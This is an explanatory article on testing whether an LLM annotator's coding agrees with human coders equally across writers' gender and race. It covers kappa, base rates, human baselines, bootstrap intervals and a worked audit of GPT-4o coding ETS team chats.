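# Testing whether an LLM annotator agrees with human coders equally across gender and racial groups

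## What is compared when a model's coding is checked against people's

In the social sciences and educational testing, coding means sorting pieces of text, such as chat messages, survey answers, interview transcripts or essays, into categories according to written rules. The rules and category definitions make up a codebook. Trained people used to do this work by hand, which is slow and expensive. Researchers and testing organisations now often give the codebook to a large language model (LLM), a program that produces text in response to written instructions, and use it to assign the categories. A model used this way is called an LLM annotator, and a person who does the same job is called a human coder.

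Before relying on an LLM annotator, researchers usually compare its labels with human coders' labels for the same sample of texts. This often produces one agreement figure for the whole sample. Testing whether agreement is equally good across genders or racial groups requires a separate comparison, and the result can depend on whether the texts are grouped by who wrote them or by who coded them.

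### Coding one message

*Automated Coding of Communication Data Using ChatGPT* (Hao, Cui and colleagues, 2025) uses messages that four-person teams typed while solving a problem together. The codebook, from the US testing organisation ETS, has five categories: maintaining communication (greetings, jokes, technical trouble), keeping the team on task, eliciting information, sharing information, and acknowledging a teammate's input, which includes agreeing, disagreeing and proposing a compromise.

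The codebook lists the message "can't do afternoons, how about evenings?" under acknowledging. The writer is turning down one proposal and offering another. But the message also ends in a question mark and invites a reply, so a coder might well file it under eliciting information, where the codebook lists a very similar message, "So how about ABC if we all agree?"

Two trained people read each message separately and assign it a category. If they disagree, the researchers can ask them to settle the case by discussion, take the majority label among several coders, or, as Hao and colleagues did, use the more expert coder's label. The final labels are the reference standard. The model then gets roughly what a new coder would get: a statement of the task, the definitions, about ten examples per category, and the messages. The agreement rate is the share of messages on which the model's label matches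 the reference standard.

A model that "gets a message wrong" has coded it differently from a particular person or panel. That is usually good evidence that the model made an error, but human coders also make mistakes and can be biased.

### What an overall figure can hide

An agreement rate for the whole sample depends mostly on the largest groups. In the ETS chat data, White participants wrote 6,002 of the 7,995 messages in the analysis by race, and Black participants wrote 662. If a model's agreement rate were 20 percentage points lower on Black participants' messages than on everyone else's, the gap would lower the overall rate by less than two points.

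A similar problem appeared with e-rater, an ETS essay-scoring program much older than LLMs. In *Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays*, Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali (2014) compared its scores with human scores by gender, ethnicity and country on the GRE, a test for admission to graduate school. The average human and e-rater scores were almost identical for most groups, but e-rater scored essays from mainland China much higher than people did. The researchers found no such gap for other Asian countries, or even for Taiwan, so a single category for all Asian test takers would probably have made the problem harder to see here too.

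Who is harmed by a model's coding errors depends on what the labels are for. In testing, it is the test takers. Madnani, Loukina and colleagues (2017), in *Building Better Open-Source Tools to Support Fairness in Automated Scoring*, point out that unfair scores can deny people careers and resources they deserve. Matthew Johnson and Daniel McCaffrey, in a chapter of Yaneva and von Davier's *Advancing Natural Language Processing in Educational Assessment* (2023), say that computers score tens of millions of US school students' responses. In a survey, poor coding of one group's open-ended answers misreports what that group thinks. Readers of research can be misled less obviously. For example, a paper might find that women share less information than men in negotiations when the model has missed more of what women shared.

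### Groups of writers and groups of coders

Whether a model agrees with people equally well across genders can depend on the writer's gender or the coder's. The first comparison tests whether agreement is as high on texts by women as on texts by men. The second tests whether the model matches female coders as closely as it matches male coders. The same ambiguity arises with race.

An invented example shows how much the answers can differ. One woman and one man each code 200 messages, 100 by women and 100 by men, as rude or not rude. In the first case, the female coder marks 30 messages in each group of 100 as rude, the male coder marks only 10 of those 30, and model A's labels are identical to the male coder's. In the second case, the two coders agree on every message, but model B mislabels many of the messages by women.

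| | Agreement with the female coder | Agreement with the male coder |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, messages by women | 80% | 100% |
| Model A, messages by men | 80% | 100% |
| Model B, messages by women | 75% | 75% |
| Model B, messages by men | 95% | 95% |

An auditor who looked only at writers would pass model A, and one who looked only at coders would pass model B. (With one coder of each gender, model A's gap could of course be a difference between two individuals.)

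The two comparisons also need different records. To compare groups of writers, researchers must know the gender or race of whoever produced each text. To compare groups of coders, they must know who assigned each label and keep each coder's labels separate. A project that stores only its final reference standard has lost the coders' individual labels and the record of who assigned them.

### Four checks from essay scoring

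The comparison across writers has a long history in testing, where computers have scored essays since the 1960s. Ellis Page, who pioneered the method, predicted human scores from 30 features that a computer extracted from each essay, such as the number of words and the average sentence length. Johnson and McCaffrey report that these features explained about half of the variation in human scores. Later systems used better features and more powerful statistics, but their developers still judged them mainly by how closely they matched human scores. One US school testing programme, PARCC, required the machine to agree exactly with a human on at least 65% of responses, and required human–machine agreement to differ from human–human agreement by less than 5.25 points. A system could meet both requirements and still score one group of writers too low.

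An LLM can now work from the scoring guide without first being trained on thousands of human scores, but its scores still need to be compared with people's. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025), a synthesis of studies from 2022 to August 2025, found that agreement varied substantially across studies.

The most influential procedure for checking groups comes from Williamson, Xi and Breyer, in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (2012). For each group of test takers, the analyst examines four things:

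1. The difference between the average machine score and the average human score, divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of the scores). The recommended limit is 0.10 in either direction. If people give a group 3.70 on average, the machine gives it 3.55 and the standard deviation is 1, the result is −0.15 and the group needs a closer look.
2. The association between human and machine scores, for instance their correlation. A machine can get a group's average right while ranking its members badly.
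3. The reliability of the scores, meaning roughly how much of their variation reflects real differences between test takers and how much is noise.
4. How well the machine scores predict something else, such as a second human rating or an outside criterion like later grades.

Johnson and McCaffrey regard only the mean difference as a direct test of bias. It is also the only one of the four with an explicit numerical limit and, in their experience, the one people use most.

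Comparing mean scores is meaningful for essay scores, which have an order, but not for coding categories such as "eliciting information" and "acknowledging", whose numbers are just names. Suppose a human coder assigns two messages to categories 3 and 5, and the model assigns them to 5 and 3. Both averages are 4, so the mean difference is zero, even though the model matched neither label. Renumbering the categories could also turn a small mean difference into a large one without changing the coding of any message.

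With ordered scores, an analyst can also tell whether the model is harsher or more lenient than people. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026), for example, reports the direction of the model's error separately from its agreement with people. A wrong category can't be too high or too low, so Hao and colleagues dropped the mean difference and adapted the other three checks: agreement with the reference standard by group, reliability by group compared with that of two human coders, and agreement with a second human coder by group.

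### Consistent agreement is not yet fairness

Testing specialists often discuss such checks under the name "fairness", but they use the word more broadly. A test is fair if its scores mean the same thing, and support the same uses, for all groups of people who take it. Madnani and colleagues explain that differences in scores should come only from differences in the construct, the set of skills the test is supposed to measure. On a test of English comprehension, people whose first language uses the Roman alphabet have an acceptable advantage, because reading the alphabet is part of comprehending English. It would be unfair if people scored higher because they had a better screen. Unfairness can enter when people write, administer or score the test, or when they interpret the results, but comparing human and machine labels checks only the scoring.

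A score can therefore be unfair even when the model agrees perfectly with human coders for every group. For example, suppose a teamwork test counts how often each person acknowledges a teammate, and members of one group tend to show that they agree with a teammate by typing "lol" or an emoji, which the ETS codebook classifies as maintaining communication. If the human coders follow the codebook and the model reproduces all their labels, agreement is 100% for every group, but the count still understates how much that group acknowledges its teammates.

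Hao and colleagues therefore treat consistent coding as closer to a necessary condition for fairness than to fairness itself. "Necessary" may be slightly too strong, since Johnson and McCaffrey describe a case where machine scores fail a fairness criterion on a single question but are fair for the test as a whole, because what the machine misses on that question still reflects the ability the whole test measures.

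Unequal agreement does not show that the machine is at fault. In *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e‐rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, Ramineni and Williamson (2018) looked for the causes of gaps between e-rater and human scores for certain demographic groups on the GRE, and considered that e-rater, the human raters or both might be responsible. The humans seemed to apply conditional rules, whereas e-rater added up weighted features.

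### Definitions of fair scoring that conflict

Even within scoring, there is more than one reasonable thing to equalise. Loukina, Madnani and Zechner (2019), in *The many dimensions of algorithmic fairness in educational applications*, studied 26,710 spoken responses to an English test from speakers of six native languages, with human scores from 1 to 4. None of their definitions requires every group to get the same average score, since groups can differ in proficiency. They considered:

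- overall accuracy: the machine's errors are equally large for every group;
- overall difference: the machine does not score any group higher or lower, on average, than people do;
- conditional difference: speakers with the same human score get the same machine score on average, whatever their group.

The researchers then trained three scoring models and measured the share of the variation in scoring error that native language accounted for under each definition, where a smaller share means fairer scoring.

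| Scoring model | Overall accuracy | Overall difference | Conditional difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone, 77 features | 0.2% | 1.7% | 6.2% |
| A separate model for each native language | 0.3% | not significant | 13.5% |
| One model, only the 34 features least tied to native language | 0.4% | 4.5% | 3.0% |

Of the three models, the separate models do best on overall difference and worst on conditional difference. Each one centres its predictions on its own group's average, so the group averages come out right. But a Japanese speaker and a German speaker of equal skill can get different scores because German speakers as a group do better on the test. With the 77-feature model, the direction of the result for German speakers depended on the definition of difference. Compared with Spanish speakers, German speakers fared worse with the machine than with human raters overall,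 but better once the researchers held the human score constant.

A machine that ignores group membership can also fail. Loukina and colleagues simulated one by adding random noise to the human scores and training a model on the result. German speakers came out 0.13 standard deviations too low and Japanese speakers 0.11 too high, both beyond the 0.10 limit. An imprecise model pulls its predictions towards the middle of the scale, so they tend to be too low for a group with many high scores and too high for one with many low scores. Johnson and McCaffrey show that, for the best linear prediction, a group's expected gap is (*ρ*² − 1) × *d*, where *ρ* is the correlation between machine score and true score, and *d* is the distance of the group's true average from the overall average. With the simulation's correlation of 0.83 and German speakers about 0.6 points above average, the formula gives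 a drop of about 0.19 points. In the simulation, their average fell from 3.35 to 3.16.

LLMs may produce gaps in the same way. In a 2024 ETS experiment described by The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, GPT-4o scored 13,121 school essays on a scale of 1 to 6. It scored Asian American students about 1.1 points lower than human raters did, and White, Black and Hispanic students about 0.9 points lower. But Asian American students also had the highest human scores, and GPT-4o gave only three 6s, while the human raters gave 732. The researchers do not know what caused the extra deduction, but how rarely GPT-4o gave top marks could plausibly explain some of it. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) cites other studies in which machine marks bunched in the middle of the scale, or were lenient on weak work and harsh on strong work.

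Loukina and colleagues do not think any of the three definitions is more important in principle. They would accept a system with equal overall accuracy if each country used it separately and nobody compared scores across countries, but not a system with conditional differences in a high-stakes international test. All three definitions compare groups with one another, so a system that is equally inaccurate for every group could satisfy them. *Testing standards for AI-based scores in automated essay scoring* (2026) adds a requirement that accuracy be high enough in every group.

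Overall and conditional comparisons can also conflict when the categories are unordered. Suppose an LLM annotator matches the human coders on 90% of messages that share information and 60% of messages that acknowledge a teammate, whoever wrote them. If women's messages are split evenly between the two categories and 80% of men's share information, the agreement rate is 75% for women and 84% for men. The nine-point gap comes entirely from how often each group wrote each type of message, since the model does equally well for both groups within each category.

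## Measuring agreement within each group

The simplest way to compare groups is to calculate the same measure of agreement separately for each one. Researchers mostly use the agreement rate or Cohen's kappa. Either measure can differ between two groups even when the model codes both groups' texts equally well, and both are hard to interpret unless we know how well two human coders agree on the same texts.

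### The agreement rate and Cohen's kappa

Suppose a human coder and a model each decide whether 100 messages by women elicit information.

| Messages by women | Model: eliciting | Model: not eliciting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human coder: eliciting | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Human coder: not eliciting | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The two labels match on 45 + 45 = 90 messages, so the agreement rate is 90%. But two coders who flipped a coin for every message would also agree about half the time. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

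*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement rate, and *p*ₑ is the rate expected by chance if each coder used each category as often as in the table but ignored the messages' content. Both the human coder and the model chose "eliciting" half the time, so by chance they would both choose it for 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of messages and both reject it for another 25%. Therefore *p*ₑ = 0.50 and kappa = (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. With five categories the calculation is the same, except that *p*ₑ is a sum of five products.

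The correction for chance agreement matters most when one category is very common. If only 10 messages in 100 elicit information, a model that labels every message "not eliciting" agrees with the human coders 90% of the time but has a kappa of zero.

### Groups with different base rates

Now suppose the men in the sample elicit information much less often, in 10 messages out of 100. The model still matches the human coder on 90% of the messages that elicit information and 90% of those that don't.

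| Messages by men | Model: eliciting | Model: not eliciting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human coder: eliciting | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Human coder: not eliciting | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 18 | 82 | 100 |

The agreement rate is again 90%. But chance agreement is now 0.10 × 0.18 + 0.90 × 0.82 = 0.756, so kappa is 0.144 / 0.244, or about 0.59. An auditor who compared only the kappas, 0.80 for women and 0.59 for men, might conclude that the model has trouble with the way men write.

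The effect can be much larger. Gwet (2002), in *Inter-Rater Reliability*, considered two coders who each correctly label about 90% of positives and 90% of negatives. They agree on 82% of cases whatever the base rate, but kappa falls from 0.64 when half the cases are positive to 0.39 when 10% are and 0.07 when 1% are. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, give an example from veterinary medicine. Two examiners judged from the left eyes of 60 dogs whether each dog should breed, and agreed on 53 of them (88%). Because nearly all the eyes passed, kappa was only 0.18. When the researchers altered the data to make the two verdicts about equally common, while keeping 53 agreements, kappa rose to 0.77. They advise caution in comparing kappas across data sets with different base rates. This applies to comparisons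 between groups of writers, because each group's texts are in effect a separate data set.

The lower kappa for men matters in practice. By the human coder's standard, half of the 18 men's messages that the model labelled as eliciting information were mislabelled, compared with a tenth of the women's. A researcher who used the model to collect such messages would therefore get a much less accurate collection for men. This happens because men rarely wrote messages of this kind, rather than because of how the model handles men's language.

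Switching to another coefficient doesn't settle the matter. Kowalska and colleagues suggest reporting the "prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa" alongside the ordinary one. With two categories, it is twice the agreement rate minus one, so it adds no information to the agreement rate. Here it is 0.80 for both groups. Gwet's alternative, AC1, estimates chance agreement differently and reverses the result, giving 0.80 for women and about 0.87 for men. Comparing the groups within each category is more informative. For each group, this means calculating the share of the human coder's "eliciting" messages that the model also labelled "eliciting", and the corresponding share for the other category. In the example, both shares are 90% for both groups.

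### Easy and hard texts

The agreement rate was unaffected by the base rate in this example only because the model was equally accurate in both categories. When accuracy differs between categories, a difference in the groups' mix of categories can produce a gap in agreement by itself, as in the earlier example of messages that share information or acknowledge a teammate. A difference in the mix of easy and hard texts within a category can also produce a gap.

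Suppose the model agrees with the human coder on 95% of easy texts and 60% of hard ones, regardless of which group wrote them. If 80% of one group's texts are easy, its agreement rate is 0.80 × 95 + 0.20 × 60 = 88%. If only half of the other group's texts are easy, its rate is 77.5%. The 10.5-point gap comes entirely from the mix of easy and hard texts.

Differences in difficulty of roughly this size do occur. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, repeated text-classification tasks from 14 political science studies with 13 LLMs and three human coders. They set one human coder aside, called a text clear if the other two agreed about it and ambiguous if they didn't, and compared the models with the coder they had set aside. They did this for each coder in turn and averaged the results. In the seven studies where the human coders agreed most,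 the models matched the set-aside coder on about 89% of clear texts and 66% of ambiguous ones. In the other seven, the figures were 81% and 65%. At the first pair of rates, a group with 80% clear texts would have an agreement rate of about 84%, and a group with 50% clear texts would have a rate of about 78%.

An analyst can correct for this by comparing the groups separately on easy and hard texts. To get a single agreement rate for each group, the analyst can then average the easy and hard rates using the same weights for both groups. If 65% of texts were easy in each group, both rates in the invented example would be about 83%. A regression that includes difficulty as a predictor makes a similar adjustment.

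Any such adjustment needs a measure of difficulty that doesn't come from the labels being tested. The method of Nakamura and colleagues meets this condition but requires three human coders. They also found that LLMs disagree with one another more on texts that human coders label differently. In the studies with higher human agreement, two models picked at random gave different labels about 8% of the time when the three humans were unanimous and 25% of the time when they were split. Disagreement among models can therefore indicate difficulty without human coders, but using it to compare groups is risky. If LLMs in general perform poorly on one group's dialect, that group's texts will count as hard, and the adjustment will remove a gap that the audit was supposed to find.

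It therefore seems best to report both figures. The adjusted figure shows whether the model does equally well on equally hard texts, and the unadjusted one shows whose texts it mislabels more often. Small samples limit these comparisons, however. Hao and colleagues did not break their results down by coding category because too few messages would have remained in each. In one of their three tasks, for example, Hispanic participants wrote 106 messages, or about 21 per category.

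### The human–human baseline

Comparing human–model agreement across groups doesn't show how well people agree with each other on the same texts, which is the human–human baseline. In *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), people and LLMs extracted details of how research papers report their use of human annotators. The best model matched the human labels 79.9% of the time, about as often as two people matched each other (79.2%). Without that baseline, the model's score might look mediocre.

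The same agreement score can be good on one task and poor on another. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) drew three human labels for each text and measured agreement among them with Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that allows any number of coders. They then replaced one of the three labels with a model's and measured agreement again. Alpha for the all-human panels was 0.60 on the SummEval data set and 0.90 on the Loneliness data set. With a Gemini-3.7 Flash label included, it was 0.61 on both. The model therefore agreed with the human coders as well as another person would have on SummEval, but far less well on Loneliness.

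Human–model agreement also tends to rise and fall with the baseline agreement between humans. In the higher-agreement half of the studies that Nakamura and colleagues repeated, alpha averaged 0.61 between humans and ranged from 0.47 to 0.64 between humans and every model except the oldest. In the other half, it was 0.28 between humans and 0.29 to 0.44 between humans and the same models. After the researchers rewrote one unclear codebook, alpha between humans on that task rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the recent models also agreed more with the humans.

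A raw gap in agreement between groups is hard to interpret. If the model agrees with the human coder less often on messages by Black participants, it may be coding them less accurately. But those messages may also be shorter, more ambiguous, or a worse fit for the codebook, in which case a second human coder would have disagreed with the first about as often as the model did.

A fair baseline tests the model and the second coder on the same texts and against the same standard. If coder 1's labels are the standard, the analyst should compare both the model and coder 2 with coder 1. Labels that the two coders settled by discussion are a less suitable standard, because both coders helped to write them and will tend to agree with them. *Who Annotates in NLP?* therefore also compares a model with the labels that individual people gave before any reconciliation.

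The human baseline also depends on who does the coding. In the study by Nakamura and colleagues, crowd workers agreed with the three main coders less than the LLMs did, so a baseline made from crowd workers would have been easier to reach. The main coders had no training or practice round, and the researchers acknowledge that a trained team would probably have agreed more. A very low baseline is too easy to reach. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a model that labelled at random sometimes passed their test once human alpha was below 0.1, and they recommend using the test only where alpha is at least 0.2. An audit by group should check that every group meets this condition, because the average alpha can be acceptable even when people can't code one group's texts consistently.

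When the comparison is between groups of coders, the natural baseline is agreement among coders of the same group. Omar and colleagues ran their test this way on ratings of chatbot safety, drawing each panel from a single group. Four models passed when the panels mixed all coders, but only one passed in all 13 groups; the other three failed among Latinx coders. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) describes an older test that could miss such failures. It sets aside each coder in turn and checks whether the model agrees with the remaining coders about as well as that person does. The model passes if it succeeds against at least half of the coders. A coder from a small group who reads the texts differently from everyone else will agree little with the remaining coders, so the model can easily succeed against that coder without sharing the coder's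 reading.

### The difference in differences

To take the baseline into account, an analyst first calculates the model's shortfall in each group:

shortfall = human–human agreement − human–model agreement

The difference in differences is the shortfall in one group minus the shortfall in the other. It is zero when replacing the second human coder with the model lowers agreement by the same amount in both groups. Two invented models show how it can differ from the raw gap.

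| | Human–human | Human–model | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model C, messages by women | 78% | 77% | 1 point |
| Model C, messages by men | 88% | 87% | 1 point |
| Model D, messages by women | 93% | 85% | 8 points |
| Model D, messages by men | 85% | 85% | 0 points |

Model C has a raw gap of ten points, but its difference in differences is zero because people also found the women's messages harder to code. Model D has no raw gap, even though people found the women's messages easier to code, so its difference in differences is eight points.

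The baseline doesn't remove every problem with the underlying measures. Suppose that in the earlier base-rate example, a second human coder matches the first on 95% of positives and 95% of negatives in both groups. In agreement rates, the model falls five points short of the baseline for both women and men. In kappas, the baseline is 0.90 for women and about 0.76 for men, so the shortfalls are 0.10 and 0.17. The difference in differences is then 0.07, even though the model and the second coder each match the first coder at the same rates in both groups.

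A similar problem arises if hard texts reduce the model's agreement more than a human coder's. Suppose that, in both groups, the second coder matches the first on 95% of easy texts and 75% of hard ones, while the model matches the first on 95% and 60%. The model then falls short of the second coder by 3 points in a group with 80% easy texts and by 7.5 points in a group with 50%. Where the sample allows it, it is therefore safer to calculate the difference in differences within categories and levels of difficulty, or after giving both groups the same mix.

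The calculation also assumes that the human labels are accurate for both groups. If both coders misread one group's messages in the same way, they will agree with each other, and a model that makes the same mistake will show no shortfall in agreement.

### Resampling teams and people

An estimated difference in differences needs a confidence interval, a range that indicates how much the estimate might vary between samples. Testing each group's shortfall separately isn't enough, because a shortfall of the same size can be statistically significant in a large group but not in a small one, where the estimate is less precise. Hao and colleagues tested the difference between human–human and human–model kappa within each group, but not whether that difference varied between groups.

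The usual formulas for such intervals assume that every message is independent, but chat messages aren't. If the model misreads one person's habit of phrasing suggestions as jokes, it may get twenty of that person's messages wrong for the same reason. Members of a team also discuss the same proposals and pick up one another's phrases. Treating the messages as independent makes the interval too narrow, so chance differences between a few talkative people can look like differences between groups.

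A clustered bootstrap deals with this by imitating the way the data came about. It creates many new samples out of the original one, drawing whole teams and people instead of single messages:

1. Draw teams at random until the new sample has as many as the original. Put each team back after drawing it, so that some teams come up more than once and others not at all.
2. Within each team drawn, draw people in the same way until the team has its original number of members.
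3. Keep every message by each person drawn, together with all its human and model labels.
4. For each group, calculate human–human agreement, human–model agreement and the shortfall. Subtract one group's shortfall from the other's.
5. Repeat the whole process 1,000 times and sort the results. The range from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile is the 95% confidence interval.

For instance, if step 1 selects a team of Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev, step 2 might select Ben, Ben, Dev and Ana. All of Ben's messages then count twice, and none of Chloe's count.

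Hao and colleagues used this procedure for their kappas and for the shortfall within each group. The subtraction at the end of step 4 extends it to the comparison between groups. Hao and colleagues calculated both kappas on the same resamples, which matters because a resample with many ambiguous messages lowers human–human and human–model agreement together, and much of that variation cancels out in the shortfall. AltRA-Test pairs its panels for the same reason, but it resamples texts one at a time. This suits unrelated texts, but for team chats it would need to resample whole teams.

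The bootstrap needs a single identifier for each person. In the ETS data, 420 participants reported being male or female, but the gender analysis lists 538 person identifiers in 138 teams. Many people did more than one task, so some evidently appear under several identifiers, and resampling would treat them as different people. The interval is also itself uncertain for small groups, such as the 35 Black and 32 Asian participants in these data, however many messages they wrote.

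Resampling teams and writers also keeps the coders fixed, so it shows how the result might change with other participants but not with other coders. To compare groups of coders, the analyst has to resample coders within each group as well. This requires several coders in each group, so it can't be done with only one woman and one man.

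## A worked audit by the group of the writer

Hao and colleagues tested whether an LLM annotator codes messages from ETS team chats equally well regardless of the writer's gender or race. They posted the study as a preprint in October 2025, titled *Can ChatGPT Code Communication Data Fairly?*, and the *Journal of Educational Measurement* published it in summer 2026 as *Automated Coding of Communication Data Using LLM*. The study applies most of the measures described above to real data, and its results support a firmer conclusion about gender than about race.

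### The chats and the coders

The researchers recruited 431 people through Prolific, a platform where people take part in online studies for pay. Each team chatted for about 40 minutes on one of three tasks:

- Letter-to-Number (3,001 messages). Each letter stands for a number, and the team has to work out which. Members propose sums, and the system replies with a letter. If A is 1, B is 3 and C is 4, the reply to A + B is C.
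- Decision-Making (2,940 messages). The team chooses the best of several apartments. Each member sees only some of the apartments' good and bad points, so the team needs to pool what its members know.
- Negotiation (2,538 messages). The team plans a fundraising event. The same option is worth different amounts to different members, and nobody gets anything if the talks break down.

This gave 8,479 messages. Of the participants, 242 reported being female and 178 male, and 11 preferred not to answer. By race, 298 were White, 36 Hispanic, 35 Black and 32 Asian, while the other 30 were multiracial or did not report their race. The researchers excluded the 11 from the gender analysis and the 30 from the race analysis because the numbers were too small, which left 8,281 messages for gender and 7,995 for race.

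The reference standard was the label given by the more expert of the two human coders. A later version of the paper describes it slightly differently, as the expert's label when the coders agreed and an adjudicated label when they disagreed. If the second coder helped adjudicate, the human–human baseline would be somewhat too high. The study did not compare coders by gender or race.

The researchers used the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The same team had already compared GPT-4, GPT-4o and two reasoning models on five team tasks and two codebooks in *Automated Coding of Communications in Collaborative Problem-solving Tasks Using ChatGPT* (Hao, Cui and colleagues, 2024), and found that the reasoning models did not necessarily code better. For the audit, they set the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero so that repeated runs would give nearly the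 same labels. The prompt contained numbered messages and no information about who wrote them, so any difference between groups had to come from the messages themselves.

### The two regression models

The first of the study's three checks asks whether the model agrees with the expert equally often for each group of writers. For every message, the outcome *Y* is 1 if the two labels match and 0 if they don't. The simpler of the two mixed-effects logistic models, Model 1, is:

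logit *P*(*Y* = 1) = *β*₀ + *β*₁ · group + *u* + *v*

The logit of a probability is the natural logarithm of its odds. An agreement rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so its logit is ln 4, or about 1.39. On this scale, a regression can add and subtract effects without predicting a rate below 0% or above 100%.

The intercept, *β*₀, is the log-odds of agreement in the reference group, which is men in the gender analysis and White participants in the race analysis. In the race analysis it is 1.263, or agreement on about 78% of messages. The coefficient *β*₁ is the difference in log-odds between another group and the reference group. The gender analysis has one such coefficient, and the race analysis has three, which compare Black, Hispanic and Asian participants separately with White participants. For Black participants *β*₁ is −0.045, so the log-odds are 1.263 − 0.045 = 1.218, or agreement on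 about 77% of messages.

The last two terms account for the fact that messages by one person, or within one team, are not independent. Each person has an adjustment *u* and each team an adjustment *v*, which raise or lower agreement on all of that person's or team's messages. The regression assumes that these adjustments follow normal distributions centred on zero and estimates how widely they spread, instead of estimating hundreds of separate adjustments without constraint.

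Model 2 adds the task:

logit *P*(*Y* = 1) = *β*₀ + *β*₁ · group + *β*₂ · task + *β*₃ · (group × task) + *u* + *v*

The *β*₂ coefficients measure how much agreement on the reference group's messages changes from Letter-to-Number, the reference task, to Negotiation or Decision-Making. The *β*₃ coefficients, the interactions, measure whether the gap between groups changes too. With the interactions in the model, *β*₁ becomes the gap between groups in Letter-to-Number alone.

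Neither model showed a statistically significant gender difference, overall or in any task. In Model 1, none of the racial differences was significant either. The coefficients were 0.017 for Asian, 0.028 for Hispanic and −0.045 for Black participants, all close to zero, but each has a standard error of about 0.12. If agreement on White participants' messages is 78%, the 95% confidence interval for Black participants runs from about 73% to 81%, so the data do not rule out a gap of five points. Model 2 had one significant interaction, a lower rate of agreement on Black participants' messages in Negotiation. The interpretation of this interaction depends on the choice of reference group.

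Agreement varied more by task than by group. For men, it was about 79% in Letter-to-Number and 69% in Negotiation. Agreement also varied by team. In Model 1 of the gender analysis, the standard deviation of the team adjustments was 0.34, so a team one standard deviation below average had about 71% agreement and a team one above had about 83%. Adding task to the regression reduced this standard deviation to 0.22, so differences between tasks explained a good part of the variation between teams. Hao and colleagues describe the remaining variation between people and teams as modest.

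### The matching variable in DIF analysis

The researchers modelled this check on the analysis of differential item functioning (DIF), which testing organisations use to find questions that work differently for different groups. A question shows DIF if people of equal ability have different chances of answering it correctly depending on their group. Paek (2009), in *Three Statistical Testing Procedures in Logistic Regression*, writes out the usual regression, which Swaminathan and Rogers introduced in 1990:

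logit *P*(correct) = *β*₀ + *β*₁ · *T* + *β*₂ · *G* + *β*₃ · (*T* × *G*)

*T* is the person's total test score, and *G* is their group. If *β*₂ differs from zero and there is no interaction, the question is harder for one group at every level of ability (uniform DIF). If *β*₃ differs from zero, the size or direction of the difference depends on ability.

The audit borrows DIF analysis's yes/no outcome, logistic regression, comparison of focal groups with a reference group, and interaction that allows the gap to vary. But it has no equivalent of *T*, the matching variable that makes the DIF regression compare people who did equally well on the test as a whole. Without *T*, a DIF analysis would only show which group answered the question correctly more often.

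In Paek's simulations, the focal group's average ability was half a standard deviation below the reference group's. On a question without DIF, about 71% of the reference group and 60% of the focal group would answer correctly. An analyst who left out *T* would find an 11-point gap and might call the question biased, even though two people of equal ability would have the same chance of answering correctly.

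When a model codes messages, the counterpart of a test taker's ability is how easy the message is to code. Without a measure of that ease, *β*₁ in the audit combines how well the model handles a group's language with how easy that group's messages were to code, and the two effects can cancel out.

Model 2 does some matching, because it compares groups within the same task. This helps with gender because negotiation, the task with the lowest agreement, accounts for 37% of the men's messages but 24% of the women's. A comparison that ignored the task would make the LLM look worse on men's messages even if it coded men's and women's messages equally well in every task.

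Another possible matching variable is the expert's category, which would let the regression compare the groups within each category. The small numbers that kept Hao and colleagues from reporting results by category would be less of an obstacle here, because adding the category as a predictor takes four more coefficients rather than a separate estimate for every group in every category. Matching on category would not capture differences in difficulty within a category.

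### Kappa against the human baseline

For their second check, Hao and colleagues calculated Cohen's kappa between the model and the expert, and compared it with kappa between the two human coders on the same messages. The table gives the results for all three tasks together. A positive difference means the model agreed with the expert more closely than the second coder did.

| Writer's group | Messages | Human–human kappa | Human–model kappa | Difference (95% interval) |
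|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 3,744 | 0.647 | 0.654 | 0.007 (−0.044 to 0.066) |
| Women | 4,537 | 0.679 | 0.685 | 0.006 (−0.031 to 0.039) |
| White | 6,002 | 0.653 | 0.678 | 0.025 (−0.015 to 0.073) |
| Black | 662 | 0.652 | 0.613 | −0.039 (−0.089 to 0.017) |
| Hispanic | 657 | 0.667 | 0.685 | 0.018 (−0.038 to 0.081) |
| Asian | 674 | 0.746 | 0.664 | −0.082 (−0.147 to 0.004) |

The gender results are reassuring. The model's kappa is 0.031 lower for men than for women, but the second coder's is 0.032 lower, so the model matches the human baseline almost equally well for both. Much of each gap arises because the mix of tasks differs between men and women. With the same mix, the model's gap would shrink to roughly 0.014 and the human coders' would nearly disappear.

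Results for the separate tasks were similar. In Letter-to-Number and Decision-Making, the model's kappa was between 0.01 and 0.03 below the human baseline for each gender. In Negotiation, it was about 0.07 above the baseline for both men (0.565 against 0.491) and women (0.598 against 0.523). None of these differences was statistically significant. Negotiation is a hard task, and the second coder may have agreed with the expert less often on it than usual.

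For race, the model was slightly above the human baseline on messages by White and Hispanic participants and below it on messages by Black and Asian participants. The largest shortfall, 0.082 for Asian participants, is hard to classify because its *p*-value is 0.045, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, but its 95% interval just includes zero. The researchers calculated the two from the same resamples in slightly different ways. The study also made 24 such comparisons, one for each group in each task, and about one in twenty would fall below the threshold by chance if there were no real differences.

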